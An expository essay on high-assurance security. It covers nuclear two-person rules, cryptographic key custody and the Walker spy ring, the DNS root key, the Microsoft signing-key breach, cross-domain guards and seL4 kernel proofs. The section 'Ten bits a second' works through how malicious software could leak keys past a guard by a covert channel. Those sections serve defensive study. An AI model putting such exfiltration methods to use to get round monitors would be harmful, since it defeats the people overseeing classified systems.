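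Supporters of requiring a second person's consent to a presidential launch order can appeal to the reasoning behind the two-person rule. The Air Force does not leave even a carefully screened officer alone with one warhead, yet the president alone can order the use of hundreds. A president may be ill, misinformed or enraged. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, warned during the war with Iran that a president's psychology could increase nuclear risk. Their *Los Angeles Times* article proposes that the president consult congressional leaders before any first use of nuclear weapons, with possible exceptions for a declared war or a truly imminent nuclear attack.

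Opponents reply that the present system allows a rapid decision in a crisis. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. In that time, the second official might be dead, out of reach or undecided. An enemy who expected such a delay might be more tempted to strike. Air Force doctrine describes a "usability paradox", in which weapons must be usable enough to deter an attack but not so usable that one person or a mechanical error can set them off. A second official's consent might also add little if the President could appoint and dismiss that official.

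The argument from speed is strong for retaliation but much weaker for first use, when no missile is on its way. An exception for imminent attack would weaken the requirement, however, if the President alone decided what counted as imminent. A bill before Congress, quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, avoids this problem. It would bar spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had first confirmed to the President that a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies had taken place. A president would therefore have to go to Congress even to act against an attack that was about to begin. The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, but it had received no hearing when Common Dreams' *How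 to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* reported on it about a year later.

### When both people are wrong

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, believing that the missiles carried dummy warheads. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where it sat for several more hours before a ground crew noticed the warheads. Nobody knew for about 36 hours that the warheads were missing from storage.

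The missiles passed through several groups without anyone needing to act alone, and each group was supposed to check what they contained. The staff who took them out of storage, the crew who moved them and the airmen who loaded them all failed to check properly. A member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which carried dummy warheads. Each group relied on the one before it, so a single false belief defeated every check. Because of that belief, the two-person rule was not applied either, since it applies only when people know that they are dealing with a nuclear weapon. The rule's protection therefore depended partly on the accounting system, which should have identified the warheads as nuclear. Current Minuteman rules require a positive means of telling nuclear warheads from test and training shapes.

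In January 2014, the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests, often by text message. Investigators discovered the cheating during an unrelated drug inquiry and eventually implicated about 90 officers, nearly half the launch officers at the base. Nine commanders lost their posts, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

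Nobody launched or mishandled a weapon as a result. More than nine in ten officers passed when the Air Force retested its missile crews, and many of those who cheated seem to have wanted perfect scores for promotion rather than help to pass, which suggests that most knew their jobs. The cheating raises more concern about trust than about competence. The two-person rule depends on officers stopping or reporting colleagues who break the rules, and at Malmstrom dozens of certified officers had joined in the cheating or kept quiet about it. Cheating on a test is very different from helping someone to launch a missile, but it shows that certified people can develop a shared habit of breaking rules without the reliability programme detecting it.

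### Can more guards make a site less secure?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding security forces can make nuclear facilities less secure. Any new guard might be an insider who helps an attacker. Guards may also pay less attention when they expect others to catch what they miss, as the crews at Minot apparently did. Managers who feel better protected may take more risks, which can cancel out the benefit of the extra guards.

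A simple example illustrates Sagan's point about insiders. Suppose one guard in 1,000 would help thieves, and one such guard is enough for the theft to succeed. A site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one such guard, and a site with 50 has about a 5% chance.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more hopeful about overlapping checks. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews do dangerous work with few serious accidents, and attributed this partly to people constantly checking one another. But their examples mostly concern honest mistakes, while Sagan's argument also covers people who want the system to fail.

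Under the two-person rule, adding a second person does not give that person the power to act alone. If a theft needs two willing insiders, a site with 50 staff has about a 0.12% chance of employing at least two, assuming that each person's willingness is independent of the others'. With 10 staff, the chance falls to about 0.005%. The rule therefore reduces the danger from insiders at either size, but a larger staff still includes more possible conspirators. The Air Force's missile rules reflect both points by requiring at least two people for any operation with a nuclear weapon and limiting the total to the minimum that the operation needs.

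The rule gives no similar protection against inattention. Two people who each expect the other to notice a mistake may check less carefully than one person working alone.

### Keeping humans in control

A computer could, in principle, replace one or both members of a launch crew. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress made it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must require positive human actions. The policy statement sets no penalty or technical test. Congress often changes such rules through the annual defence bill, but Senate Democrats blocked the 2027 version in July 2026 to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

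At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define human control or provide a way to verify it. A leader who ordered a strike because a computer had wrongly reported an attack could still claim to have maintained human control. The statement also did not require more than one person to take part in the decision.

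## Managing the keys to classified communications

A thief can steal a cryptographic key by photographing it. Because the key is still there, an inventory won't reveal the theft as it could for a nuclear warhead, and the owners go on using the key. A thief can also copy an AI model's weights without removing them.

A cipher combines a message with a key, a secret string of symbols, to produce text that only someone with the right key can read. Designers assume that an enemy will eventually learn how the cipher works, so the secrecy of the message depends on the key. Even a sound cipher gives no protection against someone who has a copy of the key. An enemy who has recorded months of radio traffic without understanding it can read all of it after obtaining the key for those months. For that reason, the 1995 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements*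 describes expired keys as extremely sensitive.

Here, the property to guarantee in the near-worst case is that no unauthorised person ever holds a copy of the key. The attacks considered must include theft by a cleared custodian acting alone, since custodians have the easiest access. The rules list actions that nobody may take alone and records that staff must keep, but they set no numerical limit on failure.

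### From production to destruction

The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Policy for Safeguarding and Control of COMSEC Materials* (2004) requires every US department that holds keys for national security communications to put all those keys into a central control system. The U.S. Air Force's rules in *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) show how such a system handled a Top Secret key when many keys were still printed lists or paper tape in plastic canisters.

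Only the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the armed services' cryptologic branches could produce keys for distribution. Some units had machines that generated keys locally, and at least two people had to be present when a unit made a Top Secret key. Under the strictest accounting code, each item had its own number. Whoever collected it signed for it. Staff then checked it against an inventory every day or at every shift change until they destroyed or returned it, and they could not use correction fluid on the records.

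A unit normally received no more than one month's supply of keys, and no earlier than ten working days before the first key took effect. The NSA sealed many keys in packaging designed to show tampering. One cleared person could carry a sealed package across a base, but a second person had to inspect it on arrival. Once the key was out of its packaging, two people had to carry it and both sign for it.

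The unit then stored the key behind two combination locks, and no one person could open both. Staff recorded the two combinations separately, for use in an emergency. According to the U.S. Air Force, staff also changed the combinations at least once a year, and whenever someone who knew one of them lost access to the safe.

Two people loaded the key into the cipher machine. When it expired, staff had 12 hours to destroy it. If they burned it, the fire had to reduce it to white ash, and if they chopped it, no piece could be larger than five millimetres. A second person witnessed the destruction, and neither could sign the report until both had checked the machine and the area around it.

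Staff had to file a report whenever someone was alone with an unsealed Top Secret key without permission, even if nothing suggested that the person had copied it. Air Mobility Command's *COMSEC vital to mission accomplishment* warns that mere suspicion of compromise can lead the services to destroy and replace tens of thousands of copies of a key around the world. A unit therefore has a motive to persuade itself that a lapse did no harm. Its commander must open an inquiry, but the findings go to higher headquarters, the Defense Department and the NSA, which makes a lapse harder to dismiss.

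Computers now do much of this work. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) covers a system that automatically generates, distributes, accounts for and destroys electronic keys. The policy keeps the two-person requirement and the duty to report violations. Cost is a factor even here, since the stated goal is to balance timely support to users with better security and lower costs.

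### Two people, with exceptions

Two-person integrity applies the two-person rule to keys, and it also requires each person to be able to recognise a wrong act. Under the U.S. Air Force's 1997 rules, both people had to take part in handling the key. A cipher machine that contained a Top Secret key in paper or other physical form needed only a no-lone zone around it, where both people had to be present but did not both have to touch the equipment.

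The requirement did not cover sealed packages or units operating in the field, and headquarters could waive it. If an aircraft crew was unlikely to return to the base that had issued its keys, the base could presume the crew had destroyed them. The NSA may also authorise exceptions to the national standards case by case.

Each exception has a practical reason, but together they weaken the guarantee for everyone who shares the key. A hundred stations that need to talk to one another may all hold the same key. If 99 of them keep it behind two locks and the other is a field unit where one person has custody, a spy needs access only to the field unit. The security of all 100 stations' traffic then depends on that person's honesty.

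### What short lifetimes achieve

If a circuit changes its key every day, somebody who copies one day's key can read about 0.3% of a year's traffic. A burglar who photographs everything in the safe can read more, because the safe also holds keys for future days. Under the 1997 rules for issuing keys, the worst time for a burglary would be just after the next month's supply arrived, when a unit might hold two weeks of the current month's keys and all of the next month's. The burglar could then read about six weeks of future traffic, but almost no past traffic, because staff would have destroyed the old keys.

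These limits do much less against an insider who can return each month. To read a circuit's traffic for 18 years, a spy who copied one month's supply at a time would need 216 thefts. If each theft had an independent chance d of discovery, the chance of completing them all would be:

(1 − d)²¹⁶

If d, the chance of detecting each theft, is 1%, the spy would complete all 216 thefts undetected about 11% of the time. If d is 3%, that falls to about 0.1%. But d may be close to zero for a custodian alone with the keys, and then 216 thefts are hardly riskier than one. Short key lifetimes force a spy to keep coming back, which helps only if someone might notice. Even with a partner present, the formula overstates the chance of catching the spy, because a partner who missed the trick the first time will probably miss it again.

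### The Walker spy ring

John Walker was a US Navy warrant officer and communications specialist who once served as custodian of cryptographic material in Norfolk, Virginia. He sold secrets to the Soviet Union for about 18 years and made an estimated $1 million, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). At first he obtained the documents himself, but he later recruited his brother, his son and a close friend, Jerry Whitworth, who was also a communications specialist. Walker kept the ring going after he retired from the Navy. The FBI arrested him on 20 May 1985.

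Walker gave the Soviets both the daily key sheets and technical information about the cipher machines. Rijmenants (2014), who writes about the history of such machines, considers this all they needed to read the traffic. According to the naval-history blog Arnhemjim (2018), the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, gave Walker a miniature camera and a device that could read the wiring inside one machine's rotors.

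The Navy had rules for counting its keys. The national policy of 2004 only renewed and renumbered one dated 16 January 1981, so central control was required for the last four years of the spying. But an inventory detects missing keys, and Walker photographed the keys, so none went missing. He had a clearance and an official reason to open the safe, so all he needed was a camera and some time without a colleague watching.

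Two-person integrity takes away that time. Bill Carter, a retired Navy warrant officer, recalled that the Navy introduced the rule because of the Walker ring. He wrote this in a reader's comment on *The Cost of Capture* (2025), a post on the naval code-breaking blog Station HYPO. One veteran's memory is weak evidence for the rule's origin, but it fits the reason the Air Force gave in 1997, that access by one person creates more opportunities to remove or misuse a key. By then the Air Force also required people who handled Top Secret keys to enrol in a special access programme, though its rules do not connect this with Walker.

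The tightened rules would have made Walker's thefts much harder when he worked alone, but they would not have stopped two members of his ring who shared access to a safe. Walker had already shown that a spy can recruit friends and relatives.

None of the Navy's controls caught Walker. His former wife told the FBI, and by his own account his spying might have continued if she had not, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* compares his spying with the British reading of German naval signals in the Second World War, and notes that in both cases the senders didn't know their messages were being read. It dates the Soviet ability to decipher US Navy communications from 1967 to 1984. A version published by the U.S. Naval Institute as *Ultra and Walkers* ends the period in 1983, and Air Mobility Command dates the start of the sales to 1968.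 Whichever dates are right, the Soviets could read secret naval traffic for more than 15 years.

### How much damage, and who counted a million messages

Officials described the damage in general terms in the weeks after the arrest. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that there had been "serious losses, no doubt about that", and that examinations were continuing. Experts told the paper that Walker and Whitworth had had access to cipher machines and their keys, communications with missile submarines, and reports on how US attack submarines performed against Soviet vessels. Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's senior officer, said the greatest potential damage was to anti-submarine warfare. The paper reported in June that the Army and the Air Force had also begun to assess their losses.

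Many accounts add that the Soviets deciphered more than one million messages. Air Mobility Command states this as fact without citing a source. According to Station HYPO, the figure comes from Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected after Walker's arrest. Yurchenko also called the operation the greatest in the KGB's history and claimed that the Soviet Union would have won a war because of it. The figure is not a US Navy count, and Yurchenko was describing the success of his own former service.

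A total of one million messages is still plausible, because over 17 years it averages about 160 a day, which is not many for a large navy. According to Station HYPO, the USS *Pueblo*, an intelligence ship that North Korea captured in 1968, alone had received roughly 8,000 messages through a single fleet broadcast. A KGB defector put the total above one million, but the true number may never be known. The total is also a poor measure of harm, because one report of a submarine's position could matter more than thousands of supply requests.

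The claims about Vietnam are weaker. Air Mobility Command writes that the ring's betrayal is believed to have contributed to many of the 57,000 American deaths there. That would require the Soviets to have passed the messages they read to North Vietnam in time for it to act on them. Arnhemjim thinks the Soviets probably did pass on plans for bomber raids, but concedes that nobody has ever confirmed it.

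### What certification adds

Rules for handling keys assume that the cipher machine is sound. A machine might use a weak cipher, generate predictable keys or leak a key through a fault, and two honest custodians would not know.

The NSA addresses this assumption by certifying equipment. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Security* (2021) requires its organisations to use NSA-approved products to protect classified information. For controlled but unclassified information, they may instead use products validated by NIST. The NSA sets the technical standards, evaluates products against them and decides whether to allow deviations. Manufacturers must submit technical reports that meet the agency's requirements. The agency also audits some of the accounts through which units hold keys.

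The NSA's certification of a product is not permanent. Protection must last for the information's "intelligence life", the department's term for the number of years it must stay secret. A message that must stay secret for 25 years needs a cipher that will still resist attack 25 years from now, because attackers may record the message today and try to decrypt it later. Departments must therefore plan and pay for replacements before the NSA withdraws a product's certification, and must design electronics for routine updates rather than leave them unchanged for more than a decade.

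Certification therefore adds an examiner who is independent of the manufacturer and can refuse a product. Outsiders cannot judge how strong the resulting evidence is, because the public instruction specifies who must approve a device but not the tests it must pass or the failure rate the NSA would tolerate. Users have to trust the agency's competence, without a published proof that anyone with the skill could check. Approving the machines also could not have protected the Navy from Walker, because he supplied the correct keys.

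### The internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its operators can sign their entries so that a computer will detect a forged answer. The signatures form a chain that leads back to a single key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key (ICANN, 2026).

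A thief with a copy of the key could sign false entries and help send people to counterfeit sites, but could not use it to read anyone's old messages. Forgery is also harder to hide than eavesdropping, because the thief has to send the false answers to victims, who might keep them as evidence.

Staff use the key at ceremonies, usually four times a year, in which outsiders called Trusted Community Representatives take part. In a typical ceremony they sign the working keys that will sign the root of the directory for the next three months. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a page kept by the ICANN function that runs the root, lists the date and agenda of each one, including the destruction of old hardware. Military custodians are more secretive about such details. The Air Force, for example, classified even the date on which an edition of a key took effect. The DNS key's owners have to convince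 a worldwide public that nobody misuses it, and outside witnesses can help with that in a way that secrecy cannot.

ICANN has just replaced the key. Staff generated the new one, KSK-2024, in April 2024, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* dates the key's publication to 11 January 2025. It began signing the root at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. Four days later, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of effects on some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Under IANA's schedule, staff will delete it on 29 April and generate the next key a day later.

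The old key had been in use since the previous change in 2018, according to Wessels and Arends in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, who describe a planned cycle of three years. Such long lifetimes would be unacceptable for a key that protected secret messages. They are easier to defend here because a hasty replacement could do more damage than the theft it was meant to prevent. Every system that checks signatures must learn the new key before the change, and one that has not may stop finding websites for its users.

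### Microsoft's 2016 key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador in Beijing, at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, traces the break-in to a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

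When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with such a key. Anyone who has the key can sign tokens without logging in. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's token checks made it valid for business and government accounts too. Together, the two failures gave access to essentially any mailbox worldwide on Exchange Online, the company's email service.

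Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It delayed because it had difficulty strengthening the system that managed its consumer keys, and the key still worked 26 months later. Microsoft also failed to notice the intrusion and, as in the Walker case, the key's owner learned of its loss from somebody else. The State Department found the intrusion on 15 June 2023 and could investigate because it had a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service.

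The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened" and that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It blamed a corporate culture that gave security too little priority. Rob Joyce, a board member, wrote that he had since seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve (Joyce 2024, in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, ranging from theft by an insider to a secret quantum computer, but at the time of the board's report it still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule and rejected any token signed with it afterwards, the hackers' copy would have been useless by May 2023, however they had obtained it. But if they still had access, they might have stolen the replacement key.

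## Cross-domain guards between classified and open networks

Information on a classified network is often useful only if some of it can leave, unlike a cryptographic key, which can stay in a safe between uses. A coalition partner may need video from a surveillance aircraft, and a supplier without access to secret systems has to know which parts to ship. Weather reports and software updates must be brought onto the classified network.

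*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a US Department of Defense briefing, describes the equipment that connects networks of different classification. The most common kind lets someone at a secret workstation view a less sensitive network. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down to that network, and a picture of the screen comes back. A guard's task is harder because it transfers the files and messages themselves.

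Each transfer could leak a secret or let in an attack. The owner of the classified network wants protection against both, even if a foreign intelligence service has already put malicious software on one of the networks. Adam's list of threats also includes disloyal administrators and supply-chain tampering.

### Firewalls, diodes and guards

A firewall normally joins networks of the same classification. It forwards packets, the small units that make up network traffic, and blocks those that break its rules. A guard instead ends the connection on one side, extracts and inspects the content, and starts a separate connection on the other side, so no packets pass through. Engineers call this a protocol break. Adam adds that a guard allows only a few services, such as email and file transfer, and must pass special government tests, whereas commercial testing is enough for a firewall.

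A data diode is much simpler than either. In a typical design, an optical fibre runs from a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has nothing that can send light back, so even an attacker who controls every computer on both networks cannot reverse the flow. As with the weaklink in a nuclear weapon, this claim depends on known physics and on a part small enough to inspect.

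The protection a diode gives depends on which way it points.

| Device | What it enforces | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Which computers and services may communicate | Secrets or attacks inside permitted traffic |
| Diode into the classified network | Nothing leaves by this link | Malicious files on their way in |
| Diode out of the classified network | Nothing enters by this link | Any secret that software on the sending side transmits |
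| Guard | Only content that meets the release rules crosses | Secrets or attacks inside content that meets the rules |

Diodes are also awkward to use because most network software relies on the receiver confirming that data has arrived, which a diode makes impossible. The sender has to repeat data or add extra symbols that let the receiver correct errors. Adding a return wire for confirmations would remove the physical guarantee.

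Some products combine a diode with filters. Owl Cyber Defense's *U.S. Government Verifies Owl Talon Torrent™ as Approved Protocol Filtering Diode* (2026) announces government approval for a diode that breaks the protocol, checks the data and rebuilds it entirely in hardware, at up to 100 gigabits per second. The manufacturer's announcement includes no test results. The one-way flow still depends on physics, but the filtering depends on whether Owl's engineers wrote the right rules and implemented them correctly.

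### How a file gets through

Suppose a unit on a secret network sends a supply request to a contractor on an unclassified one. The file has fields for part number, quantity and delivery date, and an attached photograph of the broken part. The US government restricts access to its detailed requirements for guards, so the steps below combine functions that vendors and researchers have described publicly.

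The guard parses the file, splitting it into its fields and the photograph. Parsing is risky because a malformed file can make a faulty parser run an attacker's instructions. Designers therefore isolate the parser so that an attacker who takes it over still can't reach the unclassified network.

Next, the guard compares each part of the file with a written description of the allowed format. The part number must appear in a catalogue, the quantity must be between 1 and 9,999, and the date must fall within the next year. A file with an unlisted field fails, even if the field has no known harm. The guard also checks that the file's security label permits release.

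The guard writes a new file from the approved values and sends that instead of the original, leaving behind any macros, comments or stray bytes. It decodes a photograph into pixels and encodes them again, which removes anything an attacker has stored in the file outside the picture itself.

A second filter then checks the rebuilt file. If it finds nothing wrong, the guard releases the file. Otherwise, the guard can quarantine it for a person to examine, or remove the offending part and send the rest. In Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity*, John Meyer of the contractor Arcfield describes the newer practice of cleansing infected documents so that work can continue. This works well for an incoming file with malware attached, but it helps less with an outgoing secret, because the secret may be all the message was meant to convey.

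### Four rules for filters

Guard makers use the acronym RAIN for a design rule under which filters must be redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* presents it as a way to prevent compromise from a single point of failure. Forcepoint, another vendor, interprets the rule in *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?* as requiring two independent filters for each type of data.

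Requiring filters to be redundant, always invoked and non-bypassable rules out three different mistakes. A guard with only one image filter is not redundant, however good that filter is. If an administrator can switch off a second filter on busy days, the filters are not always invoked. A maintenance cable that connects the two networks without passing through the filters makes them bypassable.

Independence between filters is the hardest property to achieve. Two filters from different companies may use the same free library to decode images, and a flaw in that library could cause a common-cause failure, in which both filters fail together. Designers can avoid shared code, but they can't confirm independence by testing, as Butler and Finelli argued about aircraft software.

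### What a strict format can limit

*vCDS*, by Daughety, Pendleton and other Air Force and university researchers, describes a guard that uses the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard set of rules. A program may read information only at or below its own classification, and may write only at or above it. Under these rules, a secret can never move down to an open network. An outgoing guard exists to make exceptions, so its security depends on choosing them well.

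A strict format limits how much information each exception can carry. If the format allows N different messages, one message can carry at most:

log₂ N bits

With 50,000 catalogue parts, 9,999 quantities and 365 dates, the fields of the supply request can take about 182 billion forms, so each request can carry at most 37.4 bits in them. This limit is a near-worst-case guarantee because it holds for every attacker who uses those fields, provided that the filter works. But malicious software could send a 256-bit cryptographic key to the contractor's network as seven false orders. If the format also allowed a 500-character note written with 64 symbols, a single request could carry 3,000 more bits, enough for 11 keys.

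The limit also applies only to quantity. A legitimate order for 4,000 sets of Arctic clothing meets every rule, but an enemy who reads it may be able to infer where a brigade is going. Filters can make such leaks less likely by searching for forbidden words and checking labels, but no format separates harmless facts from revealing ones. Incoming files pose a similar problem. A correctly formatted map can contain false coordinates, and a valid document can exploit an undiscovered flaw in the program that opens it.

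### Ten bits a second

Somebody might notice seven strange supply orders. A covert channel is harder to notice because it need not change anything that people read. Suppose a vehicle on the secret network sends its position through a guard once a second, and the last three digits are finer than its instruments can measure. Malicious software can set those digits to any of 1,000 values without making the position less accurate, which gives it about ten free bits in every report. At ten bits a second, leaking a 256-bit key takes:

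256 ÷ 10 = 25.6 seconds

In a day, the same channel leaks:

10 × 86,400 ÷ 8 = 108,000 bytes

A channel that leaks 10 bits per second can carry 108 kilobytes a day, or roughly 18,000 words of plain text. This rate is about one ten-billionth of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link, and copying a terabyte would take some 25,000 years. Such a channel is a serious threat to a key or a short report but a poor way to steal a large archive. Changing keys daily, as the custodians of classified communications do, gives little protection, because the channel can leak a 256-bit key in 26 seconds.

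The guard can close this channel by rounding the position. The software might then leak one bit a second by sending each report slightly early or slightly late, which would reveal the key in just over four minutes. The guard can respond by releasing reports at fixed intervals, which adds delay. Daughety and colleagues, who treat covert channels as a common way for data to leak, also mention variations in a device's power use. Engineers can close or slow each channel they know of, but they can't show by testing that they have found them all. A diode pointing out of the secret network doesn't stop these leaks, because it transmits the hidden bits along with the genuine report.

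### Raise the Bar

The Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) acknowledges that past US government guards were "deficient from a development, deployment and use perspective". The government revised Raise the Bar, its strategy for improving guards, in November 2017. An NSA office maintains the requirements. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the strategy applies to every guard that protects US classified information or that companies sell for export.

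The latest version named in public documents is 4.1, dated 11 July 2022. Adam still listed it in slides from October 2024. The office updates the requirements every year and keeps them on a restricted site, so a newer version may well exist.

A guard must pass a laboratory assessment before joining the approved list. Testers examine all of a new guard's features, including any the customer does not plan to use, and later test every change. *X-ARBITOR*, an Air Force Research Laboratory announcement about one of its own guards, refers to months of rigorous assessment. Adam estimates that building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, and recommends buying or modifying an approved one where possible.

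Testing on this scale can find many faults, but the 3/n rule limits what it can prove. If a guard blocked all of a million malicious test files, the result would support an upper bound of only three failures per million, and only for attacks like those the testers had tried.

Daughety and colleagues object that existing guards run on trusted computing bases that lack formal proofs, and that outsiders cannot check the specifications or the test results. Secrecy denies information to attackers, and government testers can see what the public cannot, but users have to take the testers' word, as they do with NSA-certified cipher machines. The researchers propose running a guard on seL4, whose proofs would cover the kernel but not whether the filters correctly identify secret information.

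In January 2022, the White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022), known as NSM-8, required agencies to list the guards they were using, confirm that each had the latest patches, keep usable logs and report progress towards Raise the Bar. Agencies also had to report any lack of funding that might prevent compliance. These orders suggest that many guards in service fell short of the requirements and that NSA had no complete list of them. According to MeriTalk, the White House's summary warned that adversaries can try to use these devices to get into classified networks.

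President Trump rescinded NSM-8 on 12 June 2026, according to National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026). The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, keeps NSA in charge of testing guards but has it set requirements through the Committee on National Security Systems. The committee had until 10 September to decide which directives issued under NSM-8 should stay in force. Approvals have continued in the meantime. ExecutiveBiz's *Everfox Unveils Updated High Speed Guard* (2026) reported in August that a new version of one guard had completed its latest round of tests.

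### Who accepts the risk

A guard on the approved list still needs accreditation at each site before anyone can switch it on. The laboratory tests the product, but the risk at a site also depends on its release rules, who can reach the open network and how much harm a leak would do. In Adam's account of the approval process, officials therefore assess the expected risk before installation and the actual risk after tests at the site. They repeat the accreditation every year.

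In the Army, one senior official authorises the guard to operate, and another authorises its connection to the network after two Defense Department bodies have approved the request. Each guard normally needs its own pair of authorisations, but a single record can cover all the guards built into one type of vehicle. The policy's sample entry reads "1480 currently operating". Sharing a record saves a great deal of paperwork, but any flaw the assessors missed would be present in every vehicle of that type.

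Under the Army policy, staff must report a non-compliant guard immediately, but the two bodies then decide whether it may stay in use. NSM-8 similarly let an agency head exempt a system for military or intelligence reasons, after explaining why the added risk was acceptable and attesting that all practicable precautions had been taken. Raise the Bar is therefore not a strict minimum, because officials can keep equipment that falls below it if they think they need it, as they did with older nuclear weapons after 1968.

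Approval also has to keep up with new attacks. The Army's reference list includes a 2023 emergency directive on reducing the risk from guards on networks reachable from the internet. Adam warns that agencies cannot install a guard "and forget about it", because it needs patches and active monitoring for as long as it is in use.

### Around the boundary

In 2008, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware, later called Agent.btz, spread to both unclassified and classified networks. The Pentagon banned flash drives that November and relaxed the ban about 15 months later. In 2010, Deputy Defence Secretary William Lynn disclosed the breach in *Foreign Affairs* and blamed a foreign intelligence agency.

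Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, took information in the opposite direction. Manning had authorised access to the secret network, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables onto rewritable discs, and gave the documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. The ten-bit-per-second covert channel would take almost 18 years to leak as much data as an ordinary 700-megabyte disc holds.

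We can't judge from either case whether the military's guards worked, because the data never passed through one. A guard's guarantee holds only if there is no other route between the networks, and a person carrying a disc or a drive is another route. After the Manning disclosures, defence officials disabled writing to removable media on most computers attached to the secret network, but left it enabled on some whose users needed it.

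Those users were not necessarily breaking any rules. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022), a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, lists "sneakernet", or carrying data by hand, alongside diodes as a way to move data between networks. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that getting data from unclassified to classified systems often still meant burning CDs by hand. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the military's networks, had just won approval to use a guard for its software developers instead. A guard that is too slow or rejects too many legitimate files can therefore make a network less secure, because people with urgent work will go back to discs.

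## seL4 and the proof of an operating-system kernel

A guard's filters run on an operating system, so an attacker who takes over the operating system can bypass all of them. Its most important part is the kernel, which runs in the processor's most privileged mode. The kernel decides which program runs next, what memory each program can use and which programs can exchange messages. The hardware enforces those decisions on every other program, but nothing enforces them on the kernel. One flaw in the kernel can therefore let an attacker read or rewrite any program's memory, however well that program is written.

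The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, far more than anyone has proved correct. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only the core functions and leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to programs without special privileges. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* a machine-checked proof that the C code does what its specification requires. To their knowledge, it was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

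### From specification to machine code

The team described the kernel three times in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures, size limits and order of operations. The third description is the C code itself, which programmers wrote by hand so that it would run fast. A translator converts the code into Isabelle using a formal definition of what C instructions mean.

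Refinement connects the three. A detailed description refines a simpler one if everything the detailed version can do is something the simpler one allows. To prove this, the team defined a relation R that matches states of the detailed version, written s, with states of the simpler one, written σ. They then showed, for every possible step:

if R(σ, s) holds and the detailed version can go from s to s′, the simpler version can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds

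Two versions that start in matching states therefore stay matched however long the kernel runs. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. An engineer can usually find out whether the kernel has a certain property by studying the abstract specification, which is about a third the size of the C code.

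The steps include anything a user program might do. In the model, user programs can change any memory they can reach, in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. This is a near-worst-case guarantee with ε, the permitted chance of failure, set to zero. The only remaining risk is δ, the chance that an assumption is false.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, makes no mistakes, but compilers do make them. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the developers fixed an error that the widely used GCC compiler had introduced into the code for a single system call on one type of processor. Automatic tools developed after 2009 remove the assumption for some versions of the kernel by proving that the machine code does what the C code does.

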